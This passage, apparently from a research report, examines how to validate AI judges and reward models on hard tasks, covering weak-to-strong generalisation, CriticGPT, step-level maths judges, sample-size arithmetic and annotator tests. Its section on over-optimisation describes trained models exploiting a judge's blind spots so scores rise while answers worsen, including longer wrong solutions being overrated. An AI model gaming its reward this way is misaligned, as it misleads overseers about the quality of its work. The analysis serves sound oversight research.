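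Models trained directly on the target data reached 94% accuracy on the 15 combinations that the researchers selected as most difficult, so models were capable of judging these items. Models given standard training on the other dataset did barely better than the predictability rule. Larger models did better when the new task was merely different or harder, but not on the tests designed to separate instruction-following from other features. A developer who checked accuracy only on harder puzzles would have missed this weakness.

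### Learning from a weaker judge

Developers could also ask people to label hard work and accept that many of the labels will be wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, simulated this by having a small model take the place of the people:

1. They trained a weak model on correct labels and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a much stronger model on the weak model's labels.
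3. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to see how well it could do.

They measured the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak model scores 60% and the strong model scores 90% after training on correct labels. If the strong model trained on weak labels scores 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%.

On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the performance gap. Rewarding the strong model for confidence in its own answers raised the share recovered for the widest gap from about 25% to nearly 80%. But on the preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the strong model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Extra training on the dialogues without their labels helped, and combining it with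 stopping at the best moment, which requires correct labels, raised the share to 30–40%.

The reward-model result matters most here, because a reward model is the kind of judge the proposal needs. Burns and colleagues leave open why reward models performed worse, but they did observe overfitting. When the gap between the models was large, the strong model's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the weak model's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a theoretical paper from 2025, similarly concludes that the strong model should not train for too long, and that the weak model must be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

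Burns and colleagues also trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, which are rated by how well people do on them. Training on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300 improved results on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to about 1500. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, the trained models did no better than the untrained one, or slightly worse. The models were choosing moves rather than judging them, and the ratings reflect difficulty for people. Still, this is a clear case in which perfectly accurate labels on easy puzzles did not help on the hardest ones.

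### Making hard examples with known faults

Researchers can sometimes create hard examples for which they already know the right label. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to train CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that criticizes code. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and recorded what it was. They also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several criticisms of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on those rankings.

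The labels were more reliable when contractors knew about the bug, because they could see whether a criticism mentioned it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. The researchers suspect this was because contractors agreed less about criticisms when there was no known bug.

On code with naturally occurring mistakes, contractors preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. A person had already caught each of these natural bugs, so they were typically easier for people to spot than the inserted ones. The test therefore went from harder bugs to easier ones, not from easy to hard, although the two sets also contained different kinds of mistake.

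CriticGPT showed some ability to find problems outside code. The researchers had it criticise ChatGPT answers that a labeller had rated as flawless, most of which were not about code. Contractors reviewed the answers in which it reported a problem, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated such answers without seeing any criticism, only 6% got a similarly low rating. The comparison favours CriticGPT, because contractors reviewed only the answers it had objected to, and its criticism may have influenced them. CriticGPT also reported many more imaginary bugs than people did.

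### Newer judges of mathematical reasoning

In 2025, several groups returned to judges that score each step of a mathematical solution. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* notes that judges trained on simple or medium problems often fail on harder ones, which is the failure Sun and colleagues had hoped to avoid. To address this, the paper proposes finding related questions and showing them to the judge.

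*R-PRM* (2025) reports similar weaknesses in most of the open step-level judges it tested, especially on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, two sets of competition problems. The paper's own judge, which reasons in writing before it scores a step, had an F1 score above 60 out of 100 on every set, including those unlike its training data. *GenPRM* (2025) describes another judge that reasons first, trained on only 23,000 examples, all from MATH. On ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in worked solutions, this judge outperformed every earlier step-level judge with fewer than 72 billion parameters. The gain came mainly from recognising wrong steps.

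*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) sorted problems by difficulty and also found that a judge that reasoned did better than a standard one on the harder problems. A judge that can work through an unfamiliar problem depends less on having trained on similar ones. These results make the proposal more plausible than it was in 2024, at least in mathematics.

Performance on easy problems is still a poor way to choose among such judges. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) tested several on 500 grade-school problems and 675 from OlympiadBench. Most did about equally well on the easy problems, but they differed clearly on the hard ones. The paper's new judge came first on the hard problems, although it was slightly behind some of the others on the easy ones.

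Mathematics may also suit step-level judges unusually well. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that these judges often need a field-specific definition of a "step", which limits how well they carry over to other fields. Outcome reward models need only a label for the final result, and according to the survey they generalise better. But many judgement tasks have no such label.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

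A judge's average accuracy can be a poor guide to what happens when another model trains on its scores. Training makes highly scored answers more common, including those the judge overrates. If training continues for too long, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies this effect, which researchers call over-optimisation.

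This can happen even with a very accurate judge. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are good, and the judge scores them 1. Another 69.9% are ordinary poor answers, which it scores 0. The remaining 0.1% are poor answers with an unusual feature that the judge overrates, and it scores them 3. In a random pair with one good and one poor answer, the judge scores the good one higher 99.9% of the time.

The reward used by Stiennon and colleagues subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. If training reaches the highest possible average reward, it multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the judge's score, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A smaller β allows the model to move further:

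| β | Good answers | Ordinary poor answers | Overrated poor answers | Average score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 53.1% | 45.6% | 1.3% | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 66.8% | 21.1% | 12.2% | 1.03 |
| 0.25 | 9.1% | 0.4% | 90.5% | 2.81 |

The share of good answers more than doubles and then collapses, while the average score rises throughout. A test of the judge on ordinary answers would almost never include the kind that eventually replaces the good ones. This is why Clymer and colleagues argue that a reward model used for training must generalise well in the worst case, not only on average.

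Always taking the highest-scoring answer carries the same risk, because one overrated answer is enough to cause a mistake. With the proportions above, the chance of getting at least one overrated answer is 1.6% in 16 attempts and 64% in 1,024. Weighted voting is safer because one high score has to outweigh the combined scores of all the solutions that reach another answer. In the mathematics experiments, weighted voting did better than taking the highest-scoring solution, and Sun and colleagues suggest over-optimisation as a possible reason.

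Step-level judges have overrated wrong work during training. *VeriGate* (2026) found that the wrong solutions such a judge scored highly were generally longer, in both words and steps, than those it scored low. A model trained on these scores could learn to write longer wrong solutions, though length alone may not have caused the high scores. The paper's method combines the judge with a check of the final answer, which requires knowing the correct answer.

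Hard tasks probably increase the risk that a judge will give a wrong answer a high score. When most of a model's attempts are wrong, there are more chances for this to happen. A judge trained on easy tasks may also never have seen the kinds of mistakes that appear in hard ones.

### Whether a more accurate judge trains a better model

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. With a β of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 for the better answer raises its odds against the worse one by a factor of 1.2, while a lead of 2 raises them by a factor of 55. Two reward models could therefore rank every pair correctly and still have very different effects on training. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem with ties, where less accurate ratings often trained better models than true-or-false verdicts did.

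Direct evidence is mixed. In the RLAIF trial, a judge 15 points less accurate led to the same length-corrected win rate. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared reward models of 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all from one family and trained on the same preference data. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests, the models trained with the smaller reward models did about as well as the model trained with the largest. Size is only a rough guide to accuracy, so this does not show that accuracy is unimportant. On AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests, checking answers against a key helped more than a reward model did.

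In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the quality of the feedback clearly mattered. The researchers trained models on questions whose answers were easy or hard for a program to verify. The feedback came from either a rule-based program that compared each answer with the key or a reasoning model acting as judge.

| Source of feedback | Score after training on easy-to-verify questions | Score after training on hard-to-verify questions |
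|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 39.63 | 35.67 |
| Reasoning model as judge | 41.18 | 43.41 |

The program did worse on the hard-to-verify questions because it often failed to recognise correct answers written as complicated mathematical expressions. With the AI judge, those questions were more useful for training than the easy ones. This is one of the better results for AI feedback on hard material, and the judge did not need a reference answer. But "hard to verify" here means hard for a simple program to verify. A mathematician could check many of these answers, and a strong reasoning model may have been able to solve the questions.

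These results do not let us reliably predict a trained model's quality from its judge's accuracy. Two of the best-known studies of improved judging did not measure how it affects the trained model. Burns and colleagues stopped at measuring the reward model's accuracy. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would eventually produce better models, because testing this would have been expensive. They also note that a critic could introduce consistent new biases into the labels, which might make training worse.

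Rubrics are one way to extend this kind of training to tasks without an answer key, because individual criteria may be easy to check even when the whole answer is not. A doctor might find it easier to judge whether a reply mentions a drug interaction than whether it is good advice. But a rubric doesn't reward qualities it leaves out, so training can favour a long reply that covers every point over a short one that suits the patient better. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with rubrics do not rule this out, because an AI model graded the results.

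### The missing test

In all the easy-to-hard experiments, researchers needed hard items with labels they trusted to measure success, so they could only use tasks that people or programs could already assess. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to questions for which almost no amount of human effort produces accurate labels, such as unsolved scientific problems.

The models may also have had an advantage on these tasks that they would lack on unlabelled ones. College science questions resemble text that people have written and discussed, and Hase and colleagues could not rule out that their models had seen the test questions. Burns and colleagues warn that knowledge beyond what people have written down may be harder to draw out of a model. Clymer and colleagues point out that a model could do well on all of their tasks by imitating human judgements, which would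 not be enough on work that people cannot judge.

Some judgement tasks would remain difficult even with plenty of labels. Even if the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had agreed on every easy case, labels from those cases would not settle whose view a reward model should follow on hard cases.

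## What validation would justify trusting AI feedback on a hard task

A judge's good results on easy work do not establish that it will be reliable on a particular hard task, so a developer has to test it on that task. Where experts can supply labels, the test could go as follows:

1. Name the decision that the feedback will serve, and set the error rates that the decision can tolerate.
2. Draw a random sample of items from the actual task, with answers written by the models that the judge will assess.
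3. Divide the items by difficulty before looking at the judge's verdicts.
4. Have several experts label every item independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
5. Report the judge's true positive and true negative rates for each group, with confidence intervals.
6. Repeat the test when the judge or the judged model changes.

### Choosing the measure, the items and the labels

Which errors matter depends on the decision the feedback will inform. A clinic that sends AI-written replies to patients without human review needs a judge that very rarely accepts a dangerous reply. A developer choosing between two models can tolerate more errors, as long as the judge makes them at the same rate for both.

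The decision also determines how to measure the judge. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 AI judges with experts on 1,994 answers, each scored by three experts. The judges and the experts could all see the correct answer. The scores of 36 judges correlated at 0.80 or higher with the experts' average, but only 27 of those judges also matched individual experts about as closely as the experts matched each other. A judge that always scored 0.3 points too low, for example, could rank answers well, with a correlation of 0.95, and still have a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of only 0.45.

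The answers must come from the models that the judge will evaluate, because its error rates depend on which model wrote the answer. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong solutions but 17% of a stronger model's. The sample should also include items that experts are unsure about, which the filter in the RLAIF trial removed.

Difficulty is harder to define without an answer key. A developer could use the time experts need for each item, or the amount of disagreement between several models' answers. Using both is safer, since people and AI often find different items hard. A single figure for the whole sample can hide large differences. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six AI judges score 150 items from six benchmarks. The AI judges looked highly consistent with each other across all the items, but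 their agreement dropped sharply on the two benchmarks that required judging open-ended quality.

Independent labels are easy to compromise. For example, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a judge's agreement with reference labels on 54 code directories, but people scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those 15 labelled the rest. High agreement on such a set may mean only that two AI models give similar labels.

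Experts and AI judges also need the same instructions. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) looked at how researchers had used SummEval to test AI judges on fluency. The original raters had a definition of fluency, a scale from 1 to 5 and five summaries to compare at once. One later study gave its AI judge a different definition and a scale from 1 to 3, and another gave no definition at all. When people and AI disagree in such tests, the difference in instructions may be the cause. Chehbouni and colleagues also warn that the human ratings may not measure the intended quality, in which case matching them does little to justify trusting a judge.

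Mistakes in the expert labels can make a good judge look bad. If 80% of answers are correct and 5% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect judge will have a measured true negative rate of only 83%. When a judge and the experts disagree, other experts should recheck the item without knowing which verdict came from whom. They should also recheck some items on which the judge and the experts agreed, or the corrections will all favour the judge.

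### When to repeat the test

A newer or larger judge may not be better on the task that matters. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judges of different sizes on four datasets:

| Dataset | Accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy of Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (adversarial pairs) | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (people's votes) | 62.5% | 68.8% |
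| PandaLM (varied instructions) | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict (200 technical answers) | 59.5% | 53.0% |

The larger judge was clearly better on the adversarial pairs but no better on PandaLM. It scored lower on the technical answers, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers also tested four successive releases of another model, MiniMax M2, and found no reliable improvement from one release to the next. A developer who replaced a validated judge with its successor would therefore be guessing whether the change helped.

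Changing the prompt or the scoring scale also effectively changes the judge. Li and colleagues found that AI scores matched people's most closely on a scale from 0 to 5 and least closely on a scale from 0 to 10, although the best scale differed between benchmarks.

A judge's error rates may also depend on which model it is judging. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that researchers justify applying one set of measured error rates to several models. They can estimate Youden's J for each model and report the difference. If that difference is clearly not zero, the shared rates will distort the comparison. The paper adds that when two models are nearly tied, even a small distortion can reverse the result.

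### How many labels the test needs

The number of items needed to estimate a rate p within a margin m, at 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For a rate of 80% and a margin of 5 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 items. With 100 items the margin would be about 8 points, and with 50 it would be 11.

Each error rate needs its own 246 items, so a difficulty group needs 246 correct answers and 246 wrong ones, or 492 in total. If only a fifth of the answers in a group are wrong, experts will have to label about 1,230 answers to find 246 wrong ones.

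Several answers to the same question also provide less information than the same number of answers to different questions. With five answers per question and a correlation of 0.3 between the judge's errors on them, a developer would need about 540 answers to match the precision of 246 independent ones. The 48 proofs on which Mahdavi and colleagues tested GPT-5 are an extreme case, since they were all attempts at two problems.

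Rejecting a judge can take far fewer labels than approving one. Suppose a judge can be used only if it accepts at most 5% of wrong answers. If it accepts 10 of the first 30 wrong answers, its true false-acceptance rate is probably between 17% and 53%, and the developer can reject it without labelling more. A small first round of labelling is therefore worthwhile even when the full test would be expensive. If the developer then changes the prompt to improve the judge, the final test must use new items, because the old ones would make the judge look better than it is.

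### Testing whether a judge may replace a human rater

On a judgement task, experts may disagree so much that no single label is clearly correct. A developer can then test something more modest, namely whether the AI judge is as good as one more human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure for this. It needs at least three raters and typically 50 to 100 items:

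1. Leave out one rater.
2. On each item, see whether the judge's label or the left-out rater's label is closer to the labels of the remaining raters. The closer one wins, and a tie counts as a win for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share of wins is significantly higher than the left-out rater's share minus a margin, ε.
4. Do the same for every other rater, with a stricter threshold to allow for the repeated testing. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the raters.

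Suppose the judge wins or ties on 80 of 100 items and the left-out rater on 84. With a margin of 0.2, the judge succeeds against this rater despite doing slightly worse. Calderon and colleagues include the margin because AI labels are cheaper, so a small loss of quality may be acceptable. They used 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. Experts get the largest margin because they are the most expensive, so the test is most lenient on specialised work, where errors may do the most harm. A developer can choose a smaller margin for such work.

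On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of six models, all from 2024, passed with some choice of prompt. Results varied between qualities within the same dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models passed on features of colour, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On emotional support for queer teenagers, they all passed on sensitivity and all failed on four of the other nine qualities. A developer should therefore run the test on each quality that matters to the decision.

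The procedure requires the same raters to label many of the same items, which is often impractical with busy experts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI judge's label, and measures how much agreement among the three changes. The judge passes if disagreement very probably rises by no more than a tenth. For example, if human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44, so agreement may fall to 0.56.

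Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including recent ones, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. The results depended more on the dataset than on the judge. All the judges passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, even though human agreement on it was 0.90. On one dataset of small photographs, which also had known correct labels, eight of the nine judge-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

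Passing the test means little when the human raters barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. A judge can also pass by siding with the majority. On conversations rated for safety, four judges passed when compared with all the raters together, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups.

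Neither test can detect an error that the judge shares with the raters, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge. A judge that follows the same outdated guideline as the doctors could pass while a better-informed judge failed. On tasks where people are likely to make the same mistake, the developer therefore needs other evidence that the raters are right.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

When a developer knows a judge's error rates, a simple formula can remove much of their effect from a benchmark score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that the share of answers an imperfect judge accepts is generally a biased estimate of the share that are correct. If θ is the true share of correct answers, the judge accepts

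observed pass rate = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR)

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. The first part comes from correct answers and the second from wrong ones that the judge accepts. Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

The table applies this to a judge that accepted 60% of a model's answers on a hard task. The rates are invented.

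| Error rates used | TPR | TNR | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured on an easy task | 0.95 | 0.90 | 59% |
| Measured on the hard task | 0.80 | 0.55 | 43% |
| Hard task, TNR 5 points lower | 0.80 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Hard task, TNR 5 points higher | 0.80 | 0.60 | 50% |

Correcting with the easy-task rates changes almost nothing, which would reassure the developer. The right rates show that the model is correct less than half the time. About 26 of every 60 answers the judge accepts are wrong.

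The last two rows show that when the judge is weak, small errors in the measured rates have a large effect on the corrected pass rate, because the formula divides by Youden's J, which is only 0.35 here. Even if the true negative rate is known to within 5 points, the corrected pass rate could be anywhere from 33% to 50%. A test with 246 wrong answers would therefore be enough to describe this judge but not to correct its scores precisely.

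The correction also applies only to the average. It gives a better estimate of how many answers are correct without identifying which ones, so it is useful for a benchmark but cannot make the judge safer as a filter or improve the individual scores used in training.

### Combining a few expert labels with many AI ones

Another approach, prediction-powered inference, does not require a separate estimate of the two error rates. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. The judge labels a large set of answers, experts label a small random sample of the same kind, and the estimate is

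θ = judge's average on the large set + average of (expert label − judge's label) on the small set

If an AI judge accepts 70% of 10,000 answers, a smaller set graded by experts can correct that figure. On 300 other answers, the judge accepts 71% and experts accept 52%, a difference of 19 points. Subtracting 19 from 70 gives an estimate that experts would accept 51% of the 10,000. The expert labels remove the judge's bias, and the large set reduces the random variation.

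How much the judge helps depends on how closely its labels follow the experts'. In the best-weighted version of the method, with a very large set of AI labels, n expert labels give the precision of about

n / (1 − r²)

expert labels used alone, where r is the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts'. For the invented judge in the table, r² would be about 0.73 on the easy task and 0.125 on the hard one. A hundred expert labels would therefore be worth about 370 on the easy task but only 114 on the hard one. Without the weighting, this judge would make the hard-task estimate less precise than the expert labels alone.

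Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no method that combines its verdicts with expert labels can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. Suppose the model's answers and the judge's verdicts on them are each right 90% of the time. The saving is largest if all the judge's mistakes are rejections of correct answers. Even then, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the expert labels is only 0.44, so 100 expert labels combined with the verdicts give as precise an estimate as 180 labels alone. The limit matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge.

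In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to get more from a small number of expert labels by bounding the judge's error rates. Their method finds the pass rate and the two error rates that together make all the labels most probable, considering only error rates within bounds set from the expert-labelled sample. For instance, if the judge accepted 32 of 40 correct answers, the method would restrict the judge's true positive rate to between about 0.71 and 0.86. The range narrows with more expert labels.

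The bounds make the estimate more stable but add some bias when the true rate lies outside them, which will happen fairly often because Shen and colleagues use 75% intervals. They consider the trade-off worthwhile and report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version that sets separate bounds for different levels of the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%. Because this error is usually inversely proportional to the number of labels, these best cases are roughly equivalent to having 10% and 43% more expert labels. That would help on hard tasks, where labels are scarce, but the developer still has to collect labels on the task itself.

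### Using only the judge's confident verdicts

A judge that is unreliable on average may still be reliable when it is confident. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) accept a judge's verdict only when its confidence is high enough, and otherwise pass the item to a stronger and more expensive judge. The user chooses a level of agreement with people, and the method guarantees it for the accepted verdicts. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement, the method guaranteed more than 80% while accepting verdicts on almost 80% of the items, even though it relied partly on much cheaper models.

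A developer needs a sample that people have labelled to guarantee that an AI judge agrees with people at least 80% of the time when its confidence is above some threshold. Suppose 300 sampled items are above the threshold and the judge agrees with people on 255 of them, or 85%. The developer can then be 95% confident that the judge's agreement rate on all items above the threshold is at least about 81%, which justifies the guarantee. A developer who tries many thresholds and picks the best one needs a stricter calculation.

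The guarantee fails if the items change. Suppose that 250 of the 300 confident verdicts were on easy items, with 90% agreement, and 50 were on hard ones, with 60%. If hard items later make up half of the confident verdicts, overall agreement falls from 85% to 75%, and if they make up all of them, it falls to 60%. The judge's stated confidence stays the same, so its output doesn't reveal the drop. The developer needs a new labelled sample of hard items to set a new threshold.

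Even when the items stay the same, the guarantee applies to the accepted verdicts on average, not to each one. It is also a guarantee of agreement with people, who may be wrong. Still, if the judge's confidence tracks its accuracy on hard tasks, selective use suits them better than most alternatives because it can leave the uncertain items to experts.

### Tasks without trusted labels

When experts can't label enough work or don't know the right answer, a developer can still get partial evidence by planting errors. An expert inserts a specific mistake into work known to be sound and gives the AI judge both versions. In a legal judgment, for instance, the mistake could be a citation of a nonexistent article, like those GPT-4o overlooked in the Polish exam. The sound versions are needed because an AI judge that objected to everything would catch every planted error.

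A perfect score on a small set of planted errors doesn't show that a judge's miss rate is very low. A judge that misses 5% of such errors would still catch all 60 in a set of 60 about 4.6% of the time, so a perfect score on 60 rules out only miss rates above about 5%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out miss rates above 1% would require the judge to catch about 300 in a row.

Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. An inserted mistake can be easier to spot because it clashes with the surrounding text, whereas a natural one often follows from a misunderstanding that runs through the whole argument. Planted errors can also be harder to spot, as the bugs that contractors inserted to train CriticGPT typically were for people. High scores on planted errors are good evidence that a judge catches those kinds of error, but weak evidence that it catches other kinds. Failure is more informative,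 because a judge that misses simple planted errors is unfit to check the task alone.

Sometimes the right answer becomes known later. A biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, a higher court can overturn a judgment, and a replication can contradict a research finding. These outcomes don't depend on the opinions of the experts who labelled the work, so they can expose errors that the AI judge shares with those experts. Developers must record the AI judge's verdicts before the outcome is known, or at least use outcomes that occurred after its training, since earlier results may be in its training data.

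Using outcomes to validate an AI judge has drawbacks too. A sound treatment can fail and a reckless one can succeed, so it takes many cases to tell good judgement from luck. If people act only on the advice the judge accepts, they may never learn whether the rejected advice was good. The results may also arrive after the developer has replaced the judge.

A third kind of test has non-experts assess hard work with the help of AI feedback, and experts then check their conclusions. Researchers call this sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between that of the non-experts and the experts. A useful trial would have one group of non-experts work alone and another work with the feedback, while experts judge the same items without seeing either group's answers. If the group with feedback comes closer to the experts' judgments than both the group without it and the AI alone, the feedback is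 helping people judge rather than just giving them verdicts to copy.

The trial should also count how often people follow wrong feedback. A fluent criticism may persuade a non-expert to reject good work, and an average improvement could hide such cases. Like the easy-to-hard experiments, the trial can cover only tasks that experts can assess.

Developers can also check a judge for contradictions, which requires no labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had 13 models compare every pair of six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, while a single model wrote all six in the hard set. The judges were about three times as inconsistent on the hard set. Even the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, changed their preference on nearly a quarter of the hard pairs when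 the order was reversed.

Two contradictory verdicts on a pair can't both be right, so a judge that contradicts itself on a quarter of pairs gets at least an eighth of its verdicts wrong. Checking consistency is therefore an easy way to rule out bad judges, but it can't show that a judge is good, because one that always preferred the longer answer would never contradict itself. The human raters in Feng and colleagues' study were inconsistent on about a third of pairs in complex tasks, which is another reason to use several experts per item.

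### When AI judges agree with each other

Agreement between AI judges cannot replace expert labels if the judges share errors. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between errors in repeated votes by the same judge on LLMBar, where 0 would mean independent errors. It was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Five combined votes by Qwen3-1.7B were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single vote.

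Yang and colleagues used a formula that predicted the accuracy of these repeated votes to within 2 points. The table uses the same formula to show how correlation affects a vote, assuming three judges that are each wrong 15% of the time and can give only two verdicts.

| Correlation between errors | Majority verdict is wrong | Unanimous verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.7 | 14.5% | 10.7% |

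If the judges' errors were independent, a unanimous verdict would almost certainly be right. When their errors have a correlation of 0.7, a unanimous verdict is wrong more than 10% of the time, and a majority vote is hardly more accurate than a single judge. At a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives an error rate of about 14% for a majority vote, so the healthcare review's estimate of 11.4% was probably too low.

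Using judges from different families should help, but Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels also did worse than they would have if the judges' errors were independent. Models learn from much of the same text and may all accept the same wrong argument. Hard tasks probably make this worse, because several judges can miss the same subtle mistake. A developer can measure how correlated the judges' errors are only on items with trusted labels, so agreement among the judges cannot validate the panel. Disagreement is more useful because it identifies items that at least one judge got wrong, which are worth having an expert check.

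### Whether validation removes the saving

This kind of validation requires paying experts, an expense developers use AI feedback to avoid. Graduate-level raters in Feng and colleagues' study took about 10 minutes for each hard comparison. If three experts spend that long on each of 492 answers, one difficulty group takes almost 250 hours of expert time, and two groups take almost 500.

How much expert time the judge saves depends on how many answers it will assess after validation. Having three experts assess 100,000 answers would take 50,000 hours, and validation would take about 1% of that time. If there are only 1,000 answers, the experts could grade them all in about the time that validation takes, so there is no reason to use the judge instead.

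Frequent changes are a more serious problem, because each new judge or judged model may require another test. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts evaluate AI systems on executive decisions, notes that adding newer models gets steadily harder as the organisers lose access to the original experts. Different experts would give somewhat different results, so new scores might not be comparable with old ones.

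Developers can retest the judge on each new model with less work. They can have experts label 50 of the model's wrong answers and check whether the judge's true negative rate has changed. A sample that small would reveal a drop from 68% to 17%, but not one of a few points. On tasks with a definite answer, a confirmed reference answer can be reused for every later model, as in Krumdick and colleagues' experiments. Developers can also use the judge only on the groups of items on which it passed.

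The objection is largely right for rare, difficult and consequential work. A hospital with 40 unusual cases a year will never collect 246 of each kind of answer, and its experts have to look at every case anyway. AI feedback may still help them as a second opinion, because they can check a specific criticism against the case. The hospital would then need to know only whether its experts make better decisions with the criticism than without it, not whether the AI can judge alone.
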